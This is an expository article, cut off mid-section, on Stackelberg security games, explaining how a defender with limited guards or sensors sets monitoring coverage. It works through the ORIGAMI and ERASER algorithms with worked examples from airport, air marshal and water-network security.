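# Stackelberg security games in which a defender commits to a monitoring policy

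## The model: a defender who announces monitoring and an attacker who responds

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender has too few guards, inspectors or sensors to watch everything, and the attacker finds out how the defender spreads them before choosing where to strike. Game theorists use the model to work out how often the defender should watch each place and what loss to expect once the attacker has responded. Security agencies have applied it to airport checkpoints, air marshals on flights, harbour patrols and the protection of wildlife from poachers.

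A *deployment* is any site, system or activity that an attacker can strike and a defender can monitor, such as an airport terminal, a single flight or a stretch of forest. Most of the literature calls this a "target".

### Players, moves and payoffs

Neither player has to be one person. Kiekintveld, Jain, Pita and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, whose compact version of the model later authors took over, count a police force or a terrorist organisation as a single player so long as its members carry out a joint strategy. Play then runs in a fixed order:

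1. The defender chooses a monitoring policy, which gives each deployment a probability of being under watch.
2. The attacker learns the policy.
3. The attacker picks one deployment and attacks it.
4. A random draw with the stated probabilities settles whether a monitor is present, and both players collect their payoffs.

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, with losses below zero. Each deployment has four of them, since there are two players and a monitor is either present or absent. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues give this example for one deployment:

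| | Monitored | Unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

The attacker's gain of 30 from an unmonitored attack is larger than the defender's loss of 20, and the model doesn't require the two to match. Security games are usually not zero-sum games, in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier work on terrorism that found an attacker may care about the propaganda value of a deployment, or the cost of mounting the attack, when neither matters much to the defender. The model does require that monitoring help the defender and hurt the attacker at every deployment. A monitored attack can still harm the defender, as when guards stop a bomber but the terminal has to close.

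### Coverage and the budget

A pure strategy is a choice without randomness, such as "monitor deployments 1 and 3 today". A mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies, with a stated probability for each. With two monitors and four deployments, the defender could watch any of six pairs, and a mixed strategy gives each pair a probability.

Payoffs depend only on which deployment the attacker hits and whether a monitor is there, so the players can replace the six probabilities with the *coverage* of each deployment, which is the probability that an attack on it meets a working monitor. Monitors never fail in the basic model, so a deployment's coverage equals its monitoring probability in the policy. For deployment 1, this is the sum of the probabilities of the three pairs that include it.

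The *budget* is the total coverage the defender can provide. If *c*ᵢ is the coverage of deployment *i* and the defender has *m* monitors, each able to watch one deployment at a time, the coverages can add up to at most *m*. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues prove that the defender can turn any list of coverages within this limit, each between 0 and 1, into a random schedule, provided that every monitor can go to every deployment. An analyst can therefore work with the coverages first and construct the schedule later.

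The expected payoff of an attack on deployment *i* is an average of the two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

*c*ᵢ *U*ᶜ(*i*) + (1 − *c*ᵢ) *U*ᵘ(*i*)

*U*ᶜ(*i*) is the payoff when a monitor covers the deployment, and *U*ᵘ(*i*) is the payoff when none does. The formula applies to both players, each with their own payoffs. In the example above, with coverage of one half, the attacker expects 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 30 = 10, and the defender expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5. The attacker still expects to gain from an attack, even though they run into a monitor half the time. Each additional 0.1 of coverage lowers the attacker's expected payoff by 4 and raises the defender's by 2.5.

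### What commitment requires

In the general theory, the player who moves first is called the leader and the one who responds the follower. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) names two conditions for a Stackelberg model: the leader cannot go back on the commitment, and the follower sees it before moving. He uses a small game to show why both matter. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

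| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, Up gives the leader a higher payoff than Down whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects Up and plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down in advance, the follower does better by playing Right, and the leader gets 2.

If the leader only says "I will play Down", the follower still plays Left, because he knows the leader could earn one more unit by switching to Up afterwards. A defender who publishes an inspection rate but can quietly cut it in a busy month has the same problem. *Commitment* means choosing a policy first and then having to carry it out, whatever the attacker does.

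The leader can do even better by committing to play each action with a set probability. If she plays Down slightly more than half the time and Up the rest, the follower still does better by playing Right, and her expected payoff is close to 2.5. This works only because the follower knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Conitzer points out that if the follower could see the outcome before responding, the leader could expect at most 2, because the follower would respond to Up with Left.

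The attacker in a security game may know the defender's policy without knowing what the defender will do on a given day. He may know that police check a certain road on half of all mornings, but not whether they will check it this morning. The defender randomises because a predictable schedule would give him that information. The attacker can learn the policy even if the defender never publishes it. In *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, An and Tambe describe defenders who play one mixed strategy for months at a time while the attacker watches the site and learns the frequencies.

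### Best responses and equilibrium

A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. For the attacker, this is choosing the deployment with the highest expected payoff. Several deployments often tie for the highest, because a sensible defender moves coverage towards whichever ones look most attractive to the attacker, and this evens out their payoffs. The tied deployments form the *attack set*.

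The usual solution of the game is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. The attacker chooses a best response to the defender's policy, breaking ties in the defender's favor. The defender chooses a policy that maximizes their own payoff, given that the attacker will respond this way.

The rule about ties matters a good deal. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, gives an example with four deployments and two monitors. The table shows each deployment's payoffs and equilibrium coverage, with expected payoffs calculated from the formula in the last two columns.

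| Deployment | Defender's payoffs (monitored / unmonitored) | Attacker's payoffs (monitored / unmonitored) | Coverage | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 1/3 | 0 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 1/2 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 2/3 | 0 | −4.67 |

The attacker's expected payoff is exactly zero for every deployment, so all four are in the attack set. Under the tie rule he attacks deployment 1, and the defender's expected loss is 0.50. An attacker with the same payoffs who also wanted to hurt the defender could attack deployment 4 without lowering his own expected payoff, and the defender's expected loss would be more than nine times as large.

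Sinha and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the defender can usually induce the favourable choice with a very small policy change. In their example, the defender cuts the coverage of deployment 1 from 0.50 to 0.49. The attacker then expects a payoff of 0.02 there and zero elsewhere, so it strictly prefers deployment 1, and the defender loses 0.51 instead of 0.50. Smaller cuts bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0.50. This also explains why theorists seldom use the opposite rule, the "weak" equilibrium, in which ties go against the defender. Under that rule, the loss jumps to 4.67 when the cut reaches zero, so there is no best policy.

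*Pure or Unstable* (2026) considers finite Stackelberg games in which the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution. It proves that, with probability one, the best commitment either involves no randomness or leaves the follower with another best response that would harm the leader. Payoffs in security games have more structure than random draws, but the table shows the same weakness. The small change of policy protects a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs to the second decimal and faces an attacker who will act on a difference of 0.02. A defender without that knowledge needs a larger margin, which lowers the defender's own payoff.

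Sometimes the attacker does not see the policy, for example because officers work undercover or because surveillance may not be worthwhile. The standard solution is then the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In Conitzer's small game, the equilibrium is Up and Left, which gives the leader a payoff of 1.

### Where the model came from

Stackelberg games are named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm sets its output first and a second firm observes this and adjusts. The first firm can earn more than it would if both chose at once.

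Game theorists first studied inspection as a problem in arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or seismic signals under a nuclear test ban. In the simplest version, the inspector has fewer inspections than time periods, and the other side, which can count the inspections, may commit one violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives general formulas for games of this type. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspector's payoff is 1 for catching a violation and −1 for missing it, with the signs reversed for the violator. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the inspection for the second. The other side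 can violate at once, or wait and violate only if the inspection has been used, and its expected payoff is 1/3 either way.

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) added an announcement to Dresher's inspection model and argued that only the inspector can make one. The inspector is free to announce a mixed strategy in advance, but the inspected party has already promised to comply and cannot very well threaten in public to break its word. In von Stengel's version of this "inspector leadership", the inspector keeps the same random schedule as in the game without an announcement. The inspected party, which had mixed compliance with violation, now complies as long as any inspections remain, and the inspector's payoff rises. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveyed the field that grew out of this work and treated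 leadership as a natural part of it.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, gave a general treatment of commitment to mixed strategies. Conitzer and Sandholm had published algorithms for finding the best commitment in 2006. Sinha and colleagues date the model's use in security from the same year, beginning with the terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Early methods listed every possible assignment of monitors to deployments. With ten monitors and 100 deployments, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues count about 17 trillion assignments, whereas a list of coverages has only 100 numbers, one for each deployment.

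### Assumptions of the basic model

In this model, the game ends after a single attack. An and Tambe consider this a fair description of terrorism against infrastructure, where attacks are rare and follow long planning. It is a poor description of poaching and pickpocketing, where attackers strike repeatedly and the defender can revise the policy between attacks. The attacker must also attack somewhere, but an analyst can add the option of not attacking by including a fictitious deployment that gives both sides a payoff of zero.

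In the model, the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's payoffs, because he has seen the policy and can respond to it directly. An attacker who hasn't seen the policy must predict it, which requires knowing the defender's payoffs too. They regard assuming that he knows them as much harder to justify in practice, and suggest this may be one reason the systems in use rely on the Stackelberg version.

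The attacker is strictly rational, meaning that he calculates every expected payoff without error and chooses the highest, even if the difference is tiny. Sinha and colleagues describe a common alternative in which the attacker chooses at random but is less likely to choose a deployment as its coverage rises. The basic model also assumes that the attacker knows the policy perfectly, that the defender keeps to it, and that monitors catch every attack they examine.

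Finally, deployments are independent, so the outcome of an attack on one does not depend on whether the others had monitors. This rules out, for example, a break-in at one site that opens the way to the next. Monitors can also go anywhere in any combination, unlike air marshals, who have to fly out and back on connecting flights. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues describe a case with one monitor and three deployments, where the monitor can tour only deployments 1 and 2 or deployments 2 and 3. Coverage of one half on deployments 1 and 3 and none on deployment 2 is within the budget, but no schedule can produce it because both tours include deployment 2.

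## How monitoring is divided among unlike deployments

A defender with too few monitors has to decide how much coverage each deployment gets. In the basic model, the answer depends only on what the attacker stands to gain or lose at each one. The defender's potential losses determine how much it ends up losing under the policy, but they don't change the coverages.

### The coverage each deployment needs

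Suppose the defender wants to hold the attacker's expected payoff to some level *x*, wherever he strikes. A deployment that pays him less than *x* even without a monitor needs no coverage. Every other deployment needs just enough coverage to bring his expected payoff down to *x*:

*c*ᵢ *U*ᶜ(*i*) + (1 − *c*ᵢ) *U*ᵘ(*i*) = *x*

Solving for the coverage gives

*c*ᵢ = (*U*ᵘ(*i*) − *x*) / (*U*ᵘ(*i*) − *U*ᶜ(*i*))

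Both payoffs are the attacker's. The numerator is how much the defender must lower the attacker's payoff. The denominator is how much one full unit of coverage would lower it, which is the difference between his payoffs from an unmonitored and a monitored attack.

A lower *x* requires more coverage, so the defender can start with a high *x* and reduce it until the budget runs out. This produces the *minimax policy*, which makes the attacker's best payoff as small as possible. Every deployment with some coverage gives the attacker a payoff of exactly *x*, so all of them belong to the attack set.

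Coverage outside the attack set would be wasted, because it only lowers the payoff from attacks the attacker would not have made anyway. *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources* (Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld, 2011) shows how a defender can correct such waste. The defender takes a little coverage from a deployment outside the set, but not so much that it becomes the best one to attack, and spreads it over the attack set. This lowers the attacker's best payoff without increasing total coverage.

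Lerma and colleagues also explain why the calculation does not use the defender's losses. In this model, more coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. When the defender pushes the attacker's payoff as low as the budget allows, each deployment in the attack set therefore gets the most coverage it can have while the attacker is still willing to strike there. The defender's losses matter only when the attacker chooses among tied deployments, and the model breaks those ties in the defender's favour. A larger attack set therefore cannot hurt the defender, and it may help by adding a deployment where an attack does less damage.

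The coverages are difficult to set in practice because they depend on what each target is worth to the attacker. An airport authority can work out what a closed terminal would cost it, but it has to estimate what the terminal is worth to an attacker.

### A worked example

Take three deployments and a budget of 1, which is one monitor's worth of coverage. The defender loses nothing when a monitor is present.

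| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff, unmonitored | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Attacker's payoff, monitored | −10 | −2 | −2 |
| Defender's loss, unmonitored | 10 | 12 | 3 |

If all three deployments receive some coverage, their coverages have to add up to the budget:

(10 − *x*)/20 + (6 − *x*)/8 + (2 − *x*)/4 = 1

The solution is *x* = 1.76. Since this is below 2, the attacker's unmonitored payoff at C, the assumption that C needs coverage was correct. Putting *x* back into the formula gives the policy:

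| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.412 | 0.529 | 0.059 |
| Attacker expects | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Defender's expected loss if attacked | 5.88 | 5.65 | 2.82 |

The attacker is indifferent between the three, so under the tie rule he attacks C. The *residual loss*, the defender's expected loss after the attacker has responded, is 2.82.

B gets the most coverage even though the attacker would gain far more from A. He loses 10 when a monitor catches him at A but only 2 at B, so monitoring deters him less at B. Lowering his expected payoff by 1 takes 0.05 of coverage at A and 0.125 at B. The defender has to lower it by 8.24 at A and by only 4.24 at B, but A still needs less coverage than B. If the attacker also lost 10 when caught at B, the best coverage of B would fall to 0.31 and A would get the most.

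Simpler rules do much worse with the same budget:

| Rule | A | B | C | Attack on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.412 | 0.529 | 0.059 | C | 2.82 |
| Equal coverage | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | A | 6.67 |
| In proportion to the attacker's gain | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 | B | 8.00 |
| In proportion to the defender's loss | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0.120 | B | 6.24 |

Under equal coverage the attacker is indifferent between A and B. The table assumes that he chooses A; if he chose B, the defender's loss would be 8. Coverage in proportion to the attacker's gains puts so much on A that he would expect to lose 1.11 there, while he could still expect to gain 3.33 at B.

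The rule based on the defender's losses sets coverages close to the best ones but leaves more than twice the loss. It gives C slightly too much coverage, which makes C the least attractive of the three deployments, so the attacker goes to B. The best policy leaves a loss of only 2.82 because the attacker breaks a tie by choosing C, where the defender has least to lose. If he attacked A instead, the best policy would leave a loss of 5.88, not much better than 6.24.

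A defender who doesn't want to rely on how the attacker breaks a tie can avoid the tie by accepting a slightly larger loss. Suppose C gets no coverage and the whole budget is split between A (0.429) and B (0.571). The attacker then expects 2 at C and 1.43 at each of the other two, so he chooses C. The defender's loss is 3, which is 0.18 more than before.

### ORIGAMI: lowering the payoff step by step

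Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called ORIGAMI, short for "Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference". It builds up the attack set one deployment at a time:

1. Sort the deployments by the attacker's unmonitored payoff, from highest to lowest. Start with no coverage anywhere and only the first deployment in the attack set.
2. Take the next deployment on the list and calculate how much coverage would bring every deployment already in the attack set down to its unmonitored payoff.
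3. If the budget allows this, add that coverage. The next deployment joins the attack set, and step 2 begins again.
4. If the budget doesn't allow it, stop adding deployments. Divide the remaining budget among those in the attack set so that the attacker stays indifferent between them.
5. If some deployment would need coverage of 1 or more, the attacker's payoff can't fall below what he gets there when a monitor is certain to be present. Set *x* to that payoff, provided the budget stretches that far, and calculate all coverages from the formula.

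Some of the inequality tests in the paper's pseudocode appear to be misprints, and one of them, as printed, would end the loop on its first pass. The paper's explanation is therefore a better basis for implementing the algorithm.

In the example, the attack set starts with A alone, where the attacker expects 10. Lowering the payoff at A to 6, the level of B, takes 0.2 of coverage. Lowering both to 2, the level of C, takes another 0.2 at A and 0.5 at B. The defender has now used 0.9, and all three deployments are in the attack set, so they share the last 0.1. Lowering the payoff by one unit takes 0.05 of coverage at A, 0.125 at B and 0.25 at C, and the algorithm divides the remainder in those proportions. C therefore receives 0.059, more than half of it. The attacker's payoff falls from 2 to 1.76, as before.

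Step 5 matters when an attack pays off even though a monitor is there, for example because a foiled bombing still brings publicity. Suppose the defender has two monitors and three other deployments:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff, unmonitored | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Attacker's payoff, monitored | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Coverage | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |

Even full monitoring can't bring the attacker's payoff at P below 4. The defender monitors P fully and assigns one-third of a unit to Q, which lowers the payoff there to 4 as well. R needs no monitoring because the attacker's payoff there is only 3. This uses 1.33 of the 2 available units, and the rest can't reduce the attacker's payoff further.

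Putting the surplus on Q could make the defender worse off. With more coverage, Q would drop out of the attack set, and the attacker would certainly strike P. If the defender prefers an attack on Q at one-third coverage to an attack on a fully monitored P, Q's coverage should stay there. Lerma and colleagues add a check for this to their algorithm, and suggest leaving the surplus unused or putting it on deployments that are already unattractive to the attacker, such as R.

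ORIGAMI provably finds the best policy, because the defender cannot reduce the loss by changing it. To do so, the defender would have to raise the coverage of the deployment the attacker is going to strike. Once the budget is used up, that coverage has to come from another deployment in the attack set, which the attacker would then prefer. In the first example, moving 0.05 from B to C would make an attack on C less damaging, but the attacker would strike B instead, and the loss would rise from 2.82 to 6.25.

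Lerma and colleagues describe the same solution with a single formula. They calculate the coverage for a given *x* as above, then replace negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1. This sorts the deployments into those the defender always, sometimes or never monitors. The only unknown is *x*, and total coverage falls as *x* rises, so repeatedly halving the range closes in on the right value. For large problems this takes far fewer steps than ORIGAMI, because the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the number of deployments instead of its square.

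### ERASER: the same problem as a mathematical program

In an older method, from Conitzer and Sandholm, the defender takes each deployment in turn and, among the policies that would make the attacker willing to strike it, finds the one that minimises the loss from that attack. The defender then picks whichever of these policies has the lowest loss. In the example with A, B and C, the lowest losses are 5.88 for an attack on A, 5.65 for B and 2.82 for C, so the defender chooses the policy for C.

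Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues combine these separate problems in ERASER ("Efficient Randomized Allocation of Security Resources"). It is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that a solver maximises one quantity subject to a list of linear conditions, and some of the variables have to be whole numbers. The variables are:

- *c*ᵢ, the coverage of deployment *i*;
- *a*ᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker strikes deployment *i* and 0 if he doesn't;
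- *d*, the defender's expected payoff;
- *k*, the attacker's expected payoff.

Let *D*ᵢ and *V*ᵢ stand for the defender's and the attacker's expected payoffs from an attack on deployment *i*, which depend on its coverage. *Z* is a number much larger than any payoff in the game. The solver makes *d* as large as possible under these conditions:

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| each *a*ᵢ is 0 or 1, and they add up to 1 | the attacker strikes exactly one deployment |
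| each *c*ᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to at most *m* | the policy stays within the budget |
| *d* − *D*ᵢ ≤ (1 − *a*ᵢ)*Z* | *d* can't exceed the defender's payoff at the deployment under attack |
| 0 ≤ *k* − *V*ᵢ ≤ (1 − *a*ᵢ)*Z* | the attacker strikes a deployment that pays him the most |

The large number *Z* turns conditions on or off depending on which deployment is attacked. For the deployment under attack, 1 − *a*ᵢ is zero, so the third condition becomes *d* ≤ *D*ᵢ. For the others, the right-hand side is so large that the condition has no effect.

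The last condition works similarly. Its left half makes *k* at least as large as the attacker's payoff at every deployment. Its right half makes *k* equal to his payoff at the one he strikes, so he must be striking a best response. When several deployments tie, the solver selects the one with the highest *d*, which reproduces the tie rule of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium without a separate condition.

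ERASER doesn't require monitoring to hurt the attacker at every deployment, so it can handle cases that ORIGAMI can't, such as a site where the presence of guards attracts him. ERASER is also a mathematical program, and the main practical advantage of such a program is that an analyst can add conditions to it, such as limits on where monitors can go. It assumes that the attacker strikes only once. *Additive Security Games* (2022) is part of a later line of work in which he may strike several deployments and the payoffs are added together.

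### From coverages to actual assignments

To carry out a policy, the defender must choose at random among whole assignments, with probabilities that give each deployment its intended coverage on average. With one monitor this is easy, because each deployment's coverage is the probability of sending the monitor there.

For several monitors, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues give a geometric proof that a suitable lottery exists. They treat every list of coverages that uses the whole budget as a point in space, and these points form a solid with flat faces. At each corner of the solid, all the coverages but one must be 0 or 1. The coverages add up to the number of monitors, which is a whole number, so the last coverage must be 0 or 1 too. Each corner is therefore an assignment that places monitors at some deployments and none at the rest. Every other point in the solid is a weighted average of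 corners, and the weights are the probabilities for the lottery.

The example with four deployments and two monitors in the previous section shows how this works. The coverages there were 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. One way to build the lottery is to lay these lengths end to end along a line of length 2. The defender picks a random point in the first half of the line and a second point exactly one unit further on, then monitors the two deployments on which the points fall. The results are:

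| Monitors at | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 4 | 1/3 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/6 |

Deployment 4 appears in three rows, which add up to the required 2/3. No deployment can come up twice in one draw, because no length exceeds one unit.

The lottery uses only four of the six possible pairs. In *The Mysteries of Security Games*, Xu (2016) shows that, in general, a defender with *n* deployments never needs more than *n* + 1 different assignments. For 100 deployments this means at most 101 assignments, however many monitors there are. A security service can therefore check in advance every assignment it might use on a given day.

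### Monitors that cover several deployments at once

When a monitor makes tours, the coverage of one deployment depends on that of others. In the earlier case, one monitor can tour either deployments 1 and 2 or deployments 2 and 3. If it makes the first tour with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, deployment 1 has coverage *p* and deployment 3 has coverage *q*, so deployment 2 must have coverage *p* + *q*, the sum of the other two.

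In Xu's general description, a defender can achieve exactly those coverages that are weighted averages of the assignments monitors can carry out. Restrictions on movement rule out some assignments, so the defender can no longer achieve any coverage that depended on them.

Lerma and colleagues warn that minimising the attacker's payoff may no longer give the best policy when monitors make tours. Suppose the payoffs in the case with two tours are as follows:

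| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff, unmonitored | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Attacker's payoff, monitored | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Defender's loss, unmonitored | 10 | 1 | 10 |

If the monitor goes out every day and makes each tour half the time, the attacker's best payoff is 0, the lowest the defender can make it. But the monitor then visits deployment 2 every day, so the attacker chooses 1 or 3, and the defender expects to lose 5. If the monitor goes out only one day in five, the attacker expects 3.2 at all three deployments. He is then willing to attack 2, where the defender expects to lose 0.8.

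The defender does better here by monitoring less, because every tour protects deployment 2, where an attack would do the least harm. The defender's own losses matter again, since they are the only reason to prefer an attack on 2. An agency might reasonably hesitate to keep a monitor at home four days out of five based on this calculation, because a very small error about the attacker's payoffs could send him to deployment 1, where the loss would be 9.

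#### Schedules and types of monitor

ERASER-C (the C stands for "Constrained") adds two features to ERASER. The first is a list of *schedules*, each a set of deployments that one monitor can cover together. The second is a list of *resource types*, each with a fixed number of monitors and its own permitted schedules. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues designed ERASER-C for the US air marshals, who have to divide their coverage among some 27,000 domestic flights and more than 2,000 international ones a day. For the marshals, a schedule is a pair of flights, and the resource types can represent marshals based in different cities.

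The program gives each schedule a probability for each type of monitor. It then makes three links:

- The probabilities for all types add up to the total for that schedule.
- The totals of all schedules that include a deployment add up to its coverage.
- No type can supply more monitors than it has.

The attacker's side of the program is the same as in ERASER.

The second link can fail because the program can produce coverages higher than any lottery can deliver. Suppose there are three monitors and six deployments in two groups of three, and each monitor can cover any two deployments in the same group. The program could give each of the six possible pairs a probability of one half, which uses exactly three monitors and seems to cover every deployment with certainty. But one group always has at most one monitor, so at least one of its deployments goes unwatched.

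Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues trace the problem to "odd cycles" among the schedules, of which this triangle of pairs is the simplest. They exclude such cases from their air marshal model. If every schedule pairs an outbound flight with a return flight, three flights can't form a triangle, because two of them would go in the same direction. The program would need extra conditions for other kinds of schedule. They also report that on realistic data, simple rules of thumb produced assignments very close to the coverages the program computed.

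#### What makes a security game difficult

Xu shows that the difficulty of a security game depends on which assignments are possible, not on the payoffs. He compares the game with a simpler problem in which the defender already knows how likely the attacker is to strike each deployment. Each deployment has a weight, which is that probability multiplied by the benefit of having a monitor there. The defender looks for the single assignment that covers the greatest total weight.

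According to his main theorem, an efficient method for the puzzle yields an efficient method for the game, and the reverse is also true. "Efficient" here means that the computing time doesn't explode as the number of deployments grows. The puzzle takes a different form in each application:

| What monitors can do | Application | The puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Go to any one deployment | Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport | Pick the largest weights |
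| Go only to certain deployments | Police stations with their own areas | Match monitors to deployments |
| Cover several deployments each | Air marshals on connecting flights | Choose routes with the most weight between them |
| Move around over time | Coast Guard boats protecting the Staten Island ferries | Find the best paths through a grid of places and times |
| Work only in combination, as with an X-ray machine and a metal detector | Screening of airline passengers | Fit passengers into the limited capacity of each tool |

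Computers can solve the first two puzzles quickly, and usually the fourth. The air marshal and passenger screening puzzles are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2017) proves that even guaranteeing a good approximation is hard for these two puzzles. In experiments, the paper's approximate method was much faster than earlier ones but lost about 5% in solution quality.

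Xu's theorem also supports a practical technique called column generation. The analyst first solves the game with a short list of assignments, which gives a set of attack probabilities. Solving the puzzle then shows whether any assignment outside the list would do better against those probabilities. If so, the analyst adds it and solves the game again. The procedure ends when no outside assignment would help, and by then the list usually contains a tiny fraction of all possible assignments.

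### Networks with components of unequal importance

A sensor in a water network can detect contamination from many pipes, and several sensors may cover the same pipe. *A Network Monitoring Game with Heterogeneous Component Criticality Levels* (Milošević, Dahan and colleagues, 2019) studies how an operator should move a few sensors around such a network. Each component has an importance weight between 0 and 1. If the attacker hits a component that no sensor currently covers, the operator loses that weight and the attacker gains it. Otherwise, both get zero.

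They begin with the case in which no component is within reach of more than one sensor location. Only the most important component at each location then matters, because the attacker has no reason to choose a lesser one with the same coverage. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of that component at location *j*, and suppose the operator has *m* sensors and uses the *p* most important locations. The probability of placing a sensor at location *j* is

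*c*ⱼ = 1 − *x*/*w*ⱼ, where *x* = (*p* − *m*) / (1/*w*₁ + … + 1/*w*ₚ)

The operator's expected loss is *x*. The number *p* is the largest for which *x* doesn't exceed the weight of the last location included. This is again the indifference formula for an attacker who gets nothing when a monitor is present, which Lerma and colleagues had already derived for Stackelberg games with such an attacker.

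With one sensor and three locations weighted 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the operator uses only the first two, with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. The expected loss is 0.375. The third location gets no sensor, since an attacker who hit it would gain only 0.2. These weights are in the same proportion as the attacker's gains at A, B and C in the first example, but here the most valuable location gets the most coverage. A failed attack now has the same payoff at all three locations, so B no longer gets extra coverage because of its low penalty.

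Milošević and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, so they also work out how the attacker should randomise. He strikes the first location with probability 0.375 and the second, which is less important, with probability 0.625. If he favoured the first, the operator could keep the sensor there.

This result differs from that of an earlier model in which the operator cares only about the rate of detection and every component has some chance of coverage in any equilibrium. When components differ in importance, an operator with few sensors may ignore the least important ones, although additional sensors never reduce the number of locations in use. With a single sensor and overlapping reach, an operator can ignore any component whose weight is no greater than the expected loss.

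For larger networks with overlaps there is no such formula. A common shortcut starts from the smallest group of locations that together reach every component, known as a minimum set cover, and rotates the sensors evenly among them. One of the networks in the paper has seven components and four possible locations:

| Location | Components within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
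| 4 | 5 |

Locations 1 and 3 together cover every component. If all components have a weight of 1, an operator with one sensor can keep it at each location half the time and expect to lose 0.5. No policy can do better, because an attacker who chooses between components 1 and 4 with equal probability escapes half the time wherever the sensor is.

Even rotation works badly when the weights are far apart. Suppose components 1 and 2 have a weight of only 0.2. The attacker will then strike one of the others, and an operator who splits time evenly still loses 0.5. An operator who spends five-sixths of the time at location 3 expects to lose only 0.17. More generally, the paper's guarantee for the shortcut weakens as the gap between the largest and smallest weights grows. The paper suggests adjusting the rotation by hand if a few components stand out, or improving it with column generation.

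Milošević, Dahan and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels*, build the differences in from the start. Each component now has a security level between 0 and 1, which reflects how much effort an attack on it takes. A sensor raises the level to 1. The operator wants the weakest component to be as secure as possible on average, and proceeds in three steps:

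1. Choose a group of locations and a probability for each, on the cautious assumption that every component at a location is as weak as the weakest one there.
2. Build a lottery over sensor placements that matches these probabilities.
3. Find a group of components that all need separate sensors, and calculate the best security level that any policy could give them. No policy for the whole network can do better than this, so the operator can see how far the result from the first two steps might be from the optimum.

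They tested the method on a real water network in Kentucky, with 496 pipes and 420 possible sensor locations. Nineteen sensors would be enough to monitor every pipe at all times. With fewer, the policy's security level was on average 3.6% below the best achievable. The policy also used no more than about 20 locations, whereas the exact solution required crews to visit up to 180.

The shorter list may well be worth the small loss in security for a utility that has to send people out to valves and fire hydrants. The researchers used a real network but assigned each pipe one of four security levels at random. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can handle a network of this size and shape, but it doesn't show how well any sensor policy would protect the actual pipes.

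## What the defender gains by committing openly

In Conitzer's small game, commitment raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2.5 if the follower breaks ties in her favour. Korzhyk and colleagues use the same game to show that the leader's best strategy can depend on whether the follower sees it. She should never play Down if her strategy is hidden, but should play it half the time if she commits openly.

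A security agency can publish its monitoring probabilities, publish the actual schedule, or publish nothing. The table compares these choices for deployments A, B and C from the previous section, with one monitor:

| The attacker knows | Monitoring of A, B and C | He attacks | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the probabilities | 0.412, 0.529, 0.059 | C | 2.82 |
| nothing | 0.412, 0.529, 0.059 | A 19%, B 16%, C 65% | 3.87 |
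| the schedule | one monitor, at B or C | A | 10 |

Publishing the schedule is by far the worst choice. An attacker who knows that the monitor is at B or C strikes A, as he would if there were no monitor. If the monitor is at A, he strikes B and the loss is 12.

The first two rows have identical coverages, but the loss is 37% higher when the attacker knows nothing, entirely because of where he attacks.

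### Finding the best commitment

Conitzer and Sandholm's method solves a separate linear program for each action the follower might take, so the small game needs two. Let *p* be the probability of Up:

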